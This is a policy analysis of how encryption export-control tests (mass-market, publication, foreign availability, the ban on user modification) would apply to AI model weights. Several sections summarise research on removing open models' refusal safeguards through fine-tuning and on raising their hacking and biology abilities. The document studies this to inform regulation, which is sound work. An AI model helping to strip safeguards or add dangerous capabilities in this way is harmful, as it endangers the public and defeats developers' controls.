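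"Already widely distributed" is thus only a loose description of what the exemption covers. The usual argument for the exemption, that a licence is pointless when a foreigner can have a friend buy the product in a shop, does not yet apply to an app that has not gone on sale. A government that exempts such an app is predicting that foreigners will be able to get it once it is on open sale, whatever the licensing rules are. That prediction is usually safe, but it does not establish whether anyone would have had an equivalent if the app had never gone on sale.

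### Two models under the same conditions

Suppose a government controlled the weights of capable models, which the United States no longer does, and copied the Cryptography Note to decide which ones to release. One developer posts the weights of a general-purpose model for anyone to download. Another licenses the weights of a similar model to a dozen banks and manufacturers it has chosen, which run the model on their own servers. Both models would have to satisfy the Note's ban on easy modification, which is poorly suited to anything that users can fine-tune.

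The downloadable model meets the retail condition fairly easily. It can be free, because BIS's 2002 examples included software exported "via free or anonymous downloads". A general-purpose model interests a wide range of people, but a specialised model for designing proteins might not, so it could fail the test even if its developer posted it on the same download page.

The model would fail the test if the developer checked each applicant's name and employer and turned some away, because the case would then resemble the Canadian one. Requiring everyone to accept standard terms would probably not make it fail. The retail condition would therefore deny the exemption to a developer that takes some care over who gets its model, while granting it to one that takes none. That is consistent with a test based on availability, since screening does keep the weights from some people, but a government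 worried about misuse might be uncomfortable with it.

The licensed model fails the mass-market test because its developer selects the customers and presumably negotiates the price. Under BIS's reading, selling to companies would not by itself disqualify it. If the developer published a price and sold the same weights to any business that paid, it would have a reasonable argument for mass-market treatment in the United States, though a weaker one in Canada. A price of several million dollars would count against mass-market treatment without ruling it out.

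The installation criterion is harder to apply to model weights. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, which a good home computer can hold in memory. If it comes with an ordinary installer, a member of the public can run it. A model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte each, about thirty times the memory of a home computer with 32 gigabytes. Running it at a useful speed generally takes a group of data-centre processors and enough power and cooling for them.

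Under the British reading, an ordinary member of the public must be able to install the product without special cooling, so the small model passes and the large one fails. Because larger models tend to be more capable, the installation condition would act as a crude limit on capability, set by what people can run at home. The limit would rise as home computers improved and engineers found ways to compress models. Packaging would also matter, since an app containing the small model could pass while the bare weights file, with instructions for programmers, might not.

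This would be a strange way to measure availability. A foreign company with a data centre can download the large model as easily as the small one, and its own engineers can set it up. The Note's wording could support a more sensible reading, since the condition covers only substantial support from the *supplier*, and a developer that posts weights on a website may give none. For encryption, the two readings seldom gave different results, because equipment too complicated for the public usually came with the seller's engineers, who knew where it was going. For model weights, they give different results for the models a government would care about most, so whoever adapted the condition would have to choose between them.

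The licensed model probably also fails this condition if its developer's engineers help each customer set it up. If customers set it up themselves, it might meet the condition on the looser reading, but it would still fail the mass-market test because of how it is sold.

Both developers could meet the disclosure condition. Officials could download the open model and run it, and the other developer could give them a copy of its model or a list of its customers. But as the Note is written, officials may ask only for what they need to check the other conditions, so neither developer would have to hand over the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

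The 2002 review went further than the Note, and a similar questionnaire for models might cover architecture, training compute and test results. Timing would matter more than it did for the browser, because officials could learn most of what they needed about an encryption product from the algorithm and key length a company stated on a form, but they may have to test a model for weeks to find out what it can do. A government that copied the 2002 procedure would have thirty days to examine an open model before most foreigners could lawfully get it. Under today's self-classification, it might not learn of the model until the day of its public release.

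The Note releases only hardware and software. If the new control listed weights as technology, as the 2025 rule did, copying the Note word for word would release neither model, not even the one anyone could download. The government would first have to treat weights as software or extend the exemption to technology.

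## Publication and foreign availability as grounds for decontrol

An item can also escape export controls because someone has published it, or because buyers can get a comparable product from another country. Both grounds differ from the mass-market test, though people often confuse them with it. A mass-market program stays subject to the EAR under a less restrictive entry, whereas published software generally falls outside the EAR. Foreign availability depends on what foreign suppliers offer, not on how the exporter sells its own product.

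### What counts as published

Section 734.7 of the EAR (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*, August 2026) covers technology and software that someone has made "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting a file on a public website meets this standard, as does putting it in an open library or selling it by subscription to anyone who wants it. Model weights could therefore qualify whether they are classed as technology or as software, which is not true under the Cryptography Note.

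The exclusion for published material requires no application. The Bureau of Industry and Security's older guidance, *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, explains that the exclusion also covers technology that the export itself makes public. A physicist can send an unpublished paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal without a licence because she intends the journal to publish it. The present rule lists datasets and algorithms among the things an author may send abroad in this way. Publishing ordinary software both exports it and removes it from control, so officials first see it when the public does.

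Under the older guidance, public availability depended on access rather than readership. A doctoral thesis qualified if the university library kept it on open shelves and listed it in the catalogue, but not if readers could not easily get to it. Even an invitation-only conference could count as open if scientists in the field could apply to attend and take notes.

Price used to matter too. The guidance describes a company that sold manuals on building chip plants for about $15,000, when each cost perhaps $500 to publish. The manuals stayed under the EAR because the price exceeded the cost of reproduction and distribution. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) introduced the present definition, which has no price test. The manuals might qualify today if anyone could buy them and buyers could pass them on. A company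 that charges $15,000 is unlikely to let buyers do so, and the condition on further dissemination therefore excludes much of what the price test used to exclude.

### Why publication did not free encryption software

In December 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration kept encryption software under control even if anyone could download it. The bureau said it controlled the software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information on a computer system", not for any information the code might convey. A reader can study an encryption program to learn how it works, but a user can also run it to protect messages without understanding it.

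The export rules controlled encryption source code on a diskette but not the same code printed in a book. MIT Press had already published the source code of Pretty Good Privacy, an e-mail encryption program, in a typeface that scanners could easily read. The program's keys were far longer than the export limit, but according to Diffie and Landau, the government never challenged the book. The 1996 rule reserved the option of controlling scannable code later.

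A foreigner with a scanner could soon have turned the book into a working program, so officials would have controlled it as well if function had been their only concern. The exemption for print makes more sense as a way to avoid a court case about banning books.

### How public source code left the rules

From January 2000, people could post encryption source code on the web as long as they told the bureau. Diffie and Landau write that programmers who let anyone read their code but charged for commercial use could post it on the same terms, but needed export approval before granting a commercial licence to a foreign customer. In 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security let people export any public encryption source code after giving notice, even if the owner charged a fee or royalty on products that others built with it.

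That code was still subject to the EAR and was exported under a licence exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed it from the EAR in 2016, and in 2021 ended the notice requirement for most of it, but not for non-standard cryptography. BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* requires anyone who publishes source code for such cryptography to e-mail BIS and the encryption coordinator either a copy or its web address. Publishers who send a copy must send another whenever they change what the encryption does, while those who send a web address must write again only if the code moves.

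Diffie and Landau thought even a duty to notify might be an unconstitutional restraint on publication. They also saw little use in it, because the intelligence agencies presumably watch the web anyway.

A compiled program can pass both the mass-market test and the publication test. According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the maker of a free phone app with encryption must first classify it as mass-market. Once the maker then offers it as a free download, the app is no longer subject to the EAR. Under the same guidance, a program is not publicly available merely because it contains open-source encryption, since the developer has created a new item. By the same reasoning, a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and keeps the result to itself has probably created a new, unpublished item.

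Section 742.15 still contains the statement about functional capacity, although most of the public code it once covered is no longer controlled. BIS has applied a similar idea to guns in section 734.7, which keeps files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm under the EAR even when someone has posted them on the internet. This is probably the closest precedent for controlling published weights, which are also ready for a machine to use. BIS could add weights to that section's exceptions, though this would not retrieve any copies already abroad.

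### Bernstein and Junger

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publishing. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, used the amendment to challenge the encryption controls. He wanted to publish an algorithm called Snuffle as source code and in an academic paper, and the munitions rules required him to get the State Department's permission.

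Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the district court then held that the paper and the source code were both speech, comparing source code to mathematical and musical notation. It even suggested that object code was protected. According to the opinion in *Bernstein vs. United States Department of State*, President Clinton moved encryption to the Commerce Department shortly before one of the court's orders, and the case continued against the new rules.

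The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals also ruled for Bernstein, two to one, but only on source code. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did. The majority replied that people write source code partly for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations.

The court then withdrew this opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never happened. Diffie and Landau say the court declared the case moot after the rules changed in 2000, while Rozenshtein describes a settlement that let Bernstein post his work. On either account, the appeals opinion remains famous but has no legal force.

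*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a firmer precedent, in which the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against distributing a program for unlocking DVDs, even though it accepted that the program was speech, because the order was aimed at what the program did. The government could therefore still cite the function of source code as a reason to restrict it, though not as a reason to deny it First Amendment protection.

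### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues that model weights are much further from speech than source code is. A programmer can read a short program and see what it does, but even an expert learns almost nothing from reading billions of numbers. He compares weights to object code, which courts since *Bernstein* have avoided treating as protected expression. He accepts that the research papers and source code behind a model are different from its weights, so his argument would not allow the government to suppress an explanation of how to train the model.

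Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein add in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024) that no human writes the weights either, since a training process produces them. The finished model can also give opinions that nobody at the company holds. They were defending a California safety bill, but they concede that some AI laws would violate the First Amendment, such as a ban on models that criticise the government.

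*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, by the lawyer Paradis (2024), is the main reply. He treats a language model's weights as data that represent a huge collection of human speech. People choose what goes into that collection, and the Supreme Court protects editors who compile other people's words. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. He thinks it doesn't matter that people cannot read the numbers, since nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either. He would require the government to show that a restriction on weights was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, a test that some national security laws have passed.

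The comparison to a disc is weaker than it looks, because a player reproduces the recording that the publisher chose to release, whereas a model produces text its developer has never seen. Paradis acknowledges that models compress their sources far more than a recording does, but he finds nothing in existing law that makes this difference decisive. His argument is therefore strongest for a developer that selected its training data to express a point of view, and weaker for one that collected nearly everything it could.

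In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models. The EFF, the digital-rights group that had represented Bernstein, replied that code was still speech and that limits on access to models raised the same concerns as the old encryption controls. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thought the slogan "code is speech" was not enough and wanted lawsuits to establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression.

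A Harvard Law Review essay on the order, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, suggests that section 734.7 gives Anthropic a "plausible out" and describes the section as covering widely disseminated software. The section is stricter than that, because it requires that the software be available for the public to copy and pass on. Anthropic had many users, but it had not made the weights available in this way.

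Courts have so far said little about whether the First Amendment protects model outputs, let alone weights. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticises one of the first judges to consider the question, who was not persuaded that a language model's output is speech. In October, Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) called the status of weights unclear but still recommended building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

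If publishing weights is speech, the government may have little choice but to exempt them from export controls. Otherwise, BIS can remove the exemption, as it did for gun files.

### Foreign availability in the statutes

The Export Administration Act of 1979 gave exporters a way to argue that a control was useless. Section 4(c) barred the President from controlling goods that foreign suppliers offered without restriction, in comparable quality and in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. He could keep the control only if he had adequate evidence that lifting it would harm national security or foreign policy.

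For national security controls, the Act also let a company start a review by submitting evidence of a foreign product. If the Commerce Department agreed that the product was comparable and plentiful, it had to drop the licence requirement unless the President objected. An objection gave the United States six months, or eighteen with an extension, to persuade the foreign suppliers' governments to impose controls too. If they had not done so by then, the American requirement ended.

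Encryption companies lost the argument for decontrol based on foreign availability in 1996, when the White House decided that section 4(c) of the Export Administration Act and most of the parallel provisions for foreign policy controls would no longer apply to encryption. Officials had an obvious reason to want this, since companies could otherwise have cited every new foreign encryption product as grounds for decontrol.

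The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 replaced the 1979 Act and gave foreign availability a smaller role. Its stated policy is that unilateral controls are generally less effective on items widely available abroad. It requires the Commerce Department to set up a process for assessing comparable foreign items, including some mechanism for addressing the disparity, but it sets no deadline for ending a control. Rules made under the Act are also exempt from the usual public comment requirement, as the Bureau of Industry and Security noted when it changed the encryption rules in 2021. An exporter can still cite a rival foreign product, but it has much less power to force a decision.

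The 1979 standard is still useful for testing arguments about AI. The EFF objected to the controls on Anthropic partly because other developers were "already closing the gap". That would not have been enough under the old Act, which would have required a company to show that buyers could already get a comparable foreign model.

### Counting foreign encryption products

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* records American companies' complaints in the 1990s that the controls reduced their market share and helped foreign rivals. To support the complaint, researchers counted the rivals' products. The best-known count, which George Washington University's Cyberspace Policy Institute published in June 1999, found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a December 1997 count. At least 167 of them, about one in five, used strong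 algorithms such as Triple DES.

These numbers disproved any claim that foreigners could not make strong encryption. They were weaker evidence that the controls were useless, because a program with fifty users counted as much as one with fifty million, and most people used whatever came with their computers.

Quantity would hardly be in dispute for model weights, because each new copy costs almost nothing and a single foreign open-weight model can supply everyone. The dispute would be about quality, which is harder to settle for models than for encryption. Two programs that correctly use the same algorithm and key length protect about equally well against an eavesdropper who tries every key, but one model may be better than another at writing software and worse at chemistry.

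### Computer speed limits

Export controls on computers used a capability test, but officials kept changing the limit to suit the market. They measured a computer's "composite theoretical performance" (CTP) in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) refined a licence exception named after this measure. Fast computers help in designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes, so countries such as Russia and China faced the strictest limits short of an embargo.

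In 1996, civilian customers in those countries could buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without an individual licence. The government announced increases to 12,300 in 1999, to 20,000 and then 28,000 in 2000, to 85,000 in January 2001 and to 190,000 a year later. The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. Chip makers were improving ordinary processors so quickly that a fixed limit would soon have covered office equipment. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop machine as a supercomputer because it was fast enough to fall under export restrictions.

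An encryption company could avoid restrictions under the Cryptography Note by selling its product in shops, but a computer maker subject to the limit had to wait until officials decided that machines of that speed were common enough. This gave the government more control over timing, but every delay held back products that buyers could get elsewhere or assemble from uncontrolled parts.

The older machines were still dangerous after the increases. A computer that could help design a warhead in 1996 could do the same calculations in 2002, but the government had become less able to control who could get one. A training-compute threshold for AI models would face the same pressure to rise, and a model just below the raised threshold would be as dangerous as before.

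### The three tests compared

| | Mass-market | Published | Foreign availability (1979 Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | How the seller offers the product, and whether users can install but not alter it | The public can get the item and pass it on freely | Comparable foreign items exist in sufficient quantity |
| Who decides | Usually the maker, subject to checks by BIS | Whoever publishes it | The Commerce Department, unless the President objects |
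| What is released | That product, from the stricter encryption entries | That item, from the EAR as a whole | Every comparable American item, from the licence requirement |
| Can it be reversed? | Yes for future sales, but copies already sold stay abroad | Hardly, once people have copies | Yes, if the foreign supply ends |

Foreign availability is the easiest of the three grounds for decontrol to reverse because the government's finding does not itself put the American product into circulation. Publication is the hardest to reverse, and officials have the least chance to review it beforehand.

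### Weights under a restrictive licence

Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) warns companies that models with "open" weights may carry terms on commercial use, redistribution, attribution and deployment. Whether the weights still count as published under section 734.7 depends on which of these terms the developer imposes.

If a developer lets anyone download and share its weights but forbids their use in weapons, the weights are probably published, because the section is concerned with restrictions on dissemination, not on use. A duty to credit the developer should not change this. The licence might also require people who share the weights to attach the same terms, but this does not limit who can receive them.

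A ban on commercial use is only a slightly harder case. Under section 742.15, encryption source code can be publicly available even if its owner charges a royalty on products that others develop with it. That provision does not apply to weights, and a cautious lawyer might ask why regulators needed to include it for encryption. Still, a company that must pay before selling a product based on the weights can already obtain and share them.

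A ban on redistribution is a much more serious obstacle. If everyone can download the weights from the developer but nobody may give a copy to anyone else, the licence plainly restricts further dissemination. The developer could reply that copyright also forbids readers to reprint a library book, yet the section treats library books as published. This argument is reasonable, because the section would exclude most books if every limit on copying counted. But a reader can freely pass on what a book says without reprinting it, whereas sharing the useful content of a weights file requires copying the file.

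Some licences also exclude certain users. Meta's Llama licences, for instance, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. That affected only a few very large companies, so it would be odd to conclude that the public could not get the weights. A clause that excluded everyone in a particular country would be harder to reconcile with availability "to the public", even if the developer never asked downloaders where they lived. If the developer checked identities and turned people away, the weights would almost certainly not count as published.

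As with the retail condition, a developer that screens its users is therefore worse off than one that does not. Publishing the training code instead of the weights would not help. BIS's older guidance treats compiled software as public when its source code is public, since anyone can compile it. But producing the same weights from training code also takes the original data and possibly tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing.

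As long as weights have no entry of their own on the control list, these distinctions mostly affect whether the prohibitions on particular customers and uses apply. If BIS controlled weights again and kept the exemption for published items, a single clause about redistribution, interpreted first by the developer's own lawyers, could determine whether exporting a model to most of the world required a licence.

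## The ban on user modification, applied to models that can be fine-tuned

The second of the Cryptography Note's four conditions fits AI models worst. It requires, in the Export Administration Regulations' wording, that the "cryptographic functionality cannot be easily changed by the user". Anyone who has a model's weights can change what the model does by training it further. Whether that should keep open-weight models out of a mass-market exemption depends on the condition's purpose and on what would have to stay fixed in a model.

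### Keeping the product that officials had reviewed

The ban on user modification made it likely that buyers would run the same product that officials had examined. The technical description that a company submitted for the 2002 review would have been of little use if customers could replace the encryption afterward.

Manufacturers faced a similar restriction on their own changes. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000), a company could lengthen the keys of a reviewed product without another review, for instance by going from 56-bit DES to 168-bit triple DES, as long as it sent a letter certifying the change. On a simple count of possible keys, that multiplies an attacker's work by 2¹¹². The letter could not cover any other change to the encryption. A longer key left the rest of the government's technical description accurate, but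 a new algorithm would not have. By this time officials seem to have worried more about unfamiliar products than about stronger versions of familiar ones.

A skilled programmer can take apart and rewrite almost any program, so officials applied the condition only to changes that users could make easily.

### Crypto with a hole

A manufacturer could also leave out the encryption and provide an interface for adding it. An e-mail program, for example, might contain no strong encryption but accept any encryption module the customer plugged in. The regulations call this an open cryptographic interface, and programmers called it "crypto with a hole". It lets the customer insert algorithms or key-exchange methods without the manufacturer's help.

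An interface is closed if the manufacturer controls what goes into it. The manufacturer can design the program so that it loads only modules with the manufacturer's digital signature, a code attached to a file that shows who approved it and that nobody has altered it since. The manufacturer can also bind the module into the program when building it. Letting customers choose from a fixed list of algorithms does not make an interface open.

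The difference mattered to exporters because products with an open interface generally needed a licence for export outside the European Union and eight other countries. The October 2000 rule made an exception for subsidiaries of American companies that used the product internally (Federal Register, 2000).

Closed interfaces got much easier terms. An American company could sign a foreign firm's encryption module so that it worked with an American program. The foreign product needed no review, and the American company only had to file a limited report.

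Officials were willing to let foreign encryption into American products without examining it, as long as the manufacturer had to approve each module. The manufacturer knew which modules worked with its product and could refuse to sign one. If the interface was open, nobody could know which modules worked with the product or block any of them.

### What would have to stay fixed

To apply the condition to weights, a government would have to replace "cryptographic functionality" with a property of the model. It could choose a capability, such as skill at finding flaws in software, or the safeguard that restricts a capability, such as training to refuse requests for help with a weapon. A safeguard matters more for a model that has learned a lot of dangerous biology but refuses to discuss it than for one that never learned the biology.

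The encryption rules covered a similar case, products with "dormant" encryption, which did nothing until the manufacturer enabled it, usually with a component that the customer bought separately. *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* explains that these products were subject to the encryption controls even while the encryption was off. By analogy, a government would classify a model by what it could do without its safeguards. The case for doing so is stronger for open weights, because anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards, whereas the manufacturer kept the means of enabling dormant encryption.

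### How long safeguards survive

OpenAI tested whether extra training could stop gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, from refusing unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave the larger of the two models extra training that rewarded it for complying with such requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its performance on general tests such as a set of hard science questions. The researchers needed only mild adjustments. Other people had already posted "uncensored" versions of several earlier open models.

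Researchers have tried to build safeguards that are harder to remove, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Deep Ignorance* that further training can consistently undo the existing ones within several hundred steps or fewer. Each step is one round of small adjustments to the weights, so this is a short training run. Circuit breaking, one of the better methods, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous topics. In their experiments, it quickly stopped working even when they trained the model on ordinary encyclopedia text. A company could therefore disable this safeguard by accident while adapting a model for harmless work.

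Some open models have few effective safeguards for a user to disable. In 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their assessment, which the US standards agency NIST published, found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to write exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws.

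Open weights therefore fail the condition if the safeguard is what has to stay fixed. Only one person needs to know how to retrain the model, because everyone else can download the altered copy, probably from the same websites as the original. This answers a defender of open models who could object that the change is not easy for most users because they don't know how to retrain a model.

### Whether users can add capabilities

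If capability must stay fixed, open weights have a better case, since teaching a model a new skill is generally harder than getting it to use one it already has. Wallace and colleagues tried to measure how much capability an attacker could add. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then carried out the attack themselves, using OpenAI's training methods.

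The researchers trained the model to use a web browser and solve biology problems. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it roughly equalled o3 on average. It also scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1, an open model that was also given a browser.

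They trained the model to hack using 264 challenges from security competitions, but it barely improved. Every version failed every simulated network attack unless the researchers supplied hints. Removing refusals didn't help, because the original model had never refused these tasks. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

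OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that even the retrained model had not reached "High" capability, the company's term for an ability that would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to release the model. But its researchers list several reasons a real attacker might do better, including using larger training sets, using more elaborate tools and restoring dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

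The hacking result is now a poor guide to what further training can do. According to the launch post on Moonshot's Kimi website, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is Kimi K3 with much more training. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks, and a version of K3.1 Pro that Moonshot trained without special precautions solved 90.5 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

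Moonshot has far more expertise and computing power than OpenAI's imagined attacker, so this was not an easy change. But because K3 was an open model, another company or a government with similar resources could have trained it further without asking Moonshot and posted the result publicly.

Users can also extend a model's capabilities without changing its weights. OpenAI's earlier work found that web browsing substantially improved its models' scores on tests of biological risk, and anyone running an open model can connect it to a browser. This closely resembles an open cryptographic interface, because the user can add a component the developer has never seen, without help. Open weights therefore fail the user-modification test on capability too, although most users cannot achieve the largest improvements.

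### Leaving the dangerous material out

A developer could try to satisfy the condition by ensuring the model never learns the dangerous material. Users would then have to add that knowledge themselves, because the model would have none for them to unlock.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They listed terms associated with dangerous biology and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strictest version of the filter removed all the flagged documents, between 8 and 9 per cent of the training data. A milder version used a small AI model to identify harmless documents among those flagged in the data for the last stage of training, and kept them. This milder filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

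The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons, chosen so that the answers were harmless. A model could score 46 per cent on the original set by always picking the longest of the four answers, so they discarded questions that models could guess without knowing biology. They also used a harder version in which a model could not compare the answers. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge matched an unfiltered model's.

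The researchers then tried to restore the missing biology knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The models still showed substantial resistance, withstanding more than ten times as much training as the earlier safeguards could. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either.

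This is the best evidence that a developer could release weights whose dangerous abilities are hard for users to change, but it has limits. The retraining took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, a tiny fraction of the effort OpenAI assumed. The models were small, and the researchers did not try to make them competitive. The test measured factual knowledge, but building a weapon also takes practical skill.

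A filtered model could also use dangerous information if someone included it in the input. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences held up when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the relevant text. They point out that the model adds less in this case, because someone who can find the text can also read it without a model.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved several other sets of biological material. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without these cuts to its biology data. Once neither model refused requests, they performed about equally well on biology. Halving the text is much milder than removing it, since a model can presumably learn many of the same facts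 from the half that remains.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried something similar with hacking ability in a model near the frontier. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to write exploits rose steadily as the company increased the amount of later training. Moonshot traced the increase to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the problems the model practised on. Before releasing the weights, it trained a version without either, keeping the ordinary programming material.

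Its test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A model passed a task if it produced a working exploit within three attempts. Moonshot's results were as follows:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

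The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the unrestricted version had scored 57 points higher than K3, and the removal reversed only about a sixth of that gain. Maier calls the effect modest and points out that 81 per cent is a high score for a model that anyone can download.

Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology because it depends so heavily on ordinary programming skills. A biology filter can remove facts about particular viruses and leave the model useful for almost everything else. But a model that can understand a large program, work out where it fails and keep trying for hours already has most of what it needs to attack that program. Moonshot could not remove those skills without ruining the model as a programming assistant.

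Moonshot compared two versions as the company trained them, so the comparison doesn't show how much fine-tuning a user would need to recover the lost 9.5 points. It may take less than recovering the biology in *Deep Ignorance*, since K3.1 Pro already solves most of the tasks.

Moonshot's stated aim was to keep open weights from extending what AI can do in cyberattacks, and it did not argue that the removal made the model harmless. In effect, the company applied an availability test to its own model when it said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. DeepSeek's open model also scored higher than the released version, though only in Moonshot's own results.

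Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A delay can give defenders time to repair their software, but it does not make the weights harder to modify.

### Fine-tuning on the provider's servers

Some developers of closed models fine-tune them for customers. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a private version of the model on its own servers, and the customer uses that version through an API. This lets the customer change the model without ever holding the weights.

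Under the definition from 2000, a fine-tuning service run by the developer is not an open interface, because the customer can't insert anything without the manufacturer's help. That is too lenient for a service that automatically accepts whatever customers upload, since the fine-tuning runs on the developer's computers but nobody at the company decides what goes in. A service that offers only a few preset styles of answer is much more like a fixed list of algorithms, and a government could reasonably treat it as closed.

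Most of the difficulty is in the case between these two, where the developer accepts a customer's own data but checks it first. This resembles signing a module. But O'Brien and colleagues found that harmless text could erode a safeguard, so a developer could approve every example and still produce a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests. The developer would therefore have to test the finished model as well as the data.

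A developer that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers has more control than an encryption company had over a module it had signed, because the model never leaves those servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could also filter dangerous knowledge out of a closed model, then let trusted customers connect the model to a database containing that knowledge. This would work much like dormant encryption, since the developer would decide which customers could activate the capability. The developer loses all of this control if it gives a customer a copy of the fine-tuned weights.

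### The source code that left anyway

The ban on modification did not extend to published source code, which is about as easy to modify as software can be. From 2000, anyone could publish encryption source code after notifying the government. The Bureau of Export Administration did not require a review of foreign products made with this code, and it let the code's publishers give technical help to foreigners working with it.

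Under the October 2000 rule, companies could also export unpublished source code to any non-government customer as soon as they had filed for review, provided that the code did not contain an open interface. A bank in Brazil could therefore obtain an American company's encryption code and rewrite it. But the company needed a licence to sell the same bank a finished e-mail program with an open interface for adding encryption.

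There is a serious objection to applying the ban on user modification to open weights. For encryption, the ban affected which rules applied to a product, but it did not prevent the export of modifiable encryption. A government could likewise exempt open weights because they are published, whether or not users can alter them. BIS did this in 2025, with a separate allowance for fine-tuned models.

The objection is weaker if modification can produce something new. The ban on user modification mattered little for public source code partly because the altered versions were seldom much more dangerous than the originals. Rewriting a public 128-bit encryption program usually produced another strong encryption program, and many of those were already available. Training an open model further, however, may give it a capability that no other available model has.

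That suggests replacing the ban with a test of what users could turn the model into. OpenAI similarly recommends that developers test open models after modifying them in ways a malicious user feasibly could. Its researchers compared the results for gpt-oss with those of other open models and found that, on most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level. A model that users can change could still pass such a test if the most harmful version they could make would add little to what people can already get.

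The tester would have to decide how much money and skill to assume. A test of Kimi K3 with a million-dollar budget might have found little improvement in its hacking, but Moonshot's much larger effort raised its score from 33 per cent to more than 80. Because the weights remain in circulation, a budget that is realistic on the day of release will become too small as computing gets cheaper and training methods improve.

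Wallace and colleagues raise another problem with comparing each model only to its rivals. A series of releases could each add a little and together bring open models to a dangerous level, even if each one passed the test. They therefore recommend that developers also consider a model's absolute risk, which would bring back the capability limit that an availability test is supposed to replace.

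## Exclusions by primary function, applied to general-purpose models

The encryption rules also exclude some products based on their primary function. An internet-connected refrigerator may encrypt its messages as strongly as a secure chat program does. The rules control the program but not the refrigerator, because the refrigerator's primary function is to keep food cold and the encryption only supports that function. The exclusion applies whether shops sell the refrigerator to everyone or a factory builds it for one customer.

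### Note 4

In October 2008 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a category called "ancillary cryptography" for products in which encryption played a minor part. Companies no longer had to submit these products for review, but the products stayed in the encryption part of the control list. In December 2009 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement went further and agreed to remove qualifying products from the encryption controls altogether. BIS added this exclusion to American rules on 25 June 2010 as Note 4 to the encryption part of the list.

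The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Identifying Encryption Items* gives three conditions. The product's primary function must not be information security, computing, networking, or sending, receiving or storing information. Its encryption must only support the primary function. The company must also give officials the details they need to check both points. BIS defined the primary function as "the obvious, or main, purpose of the item", meaning the function that does not exist to support other functions.

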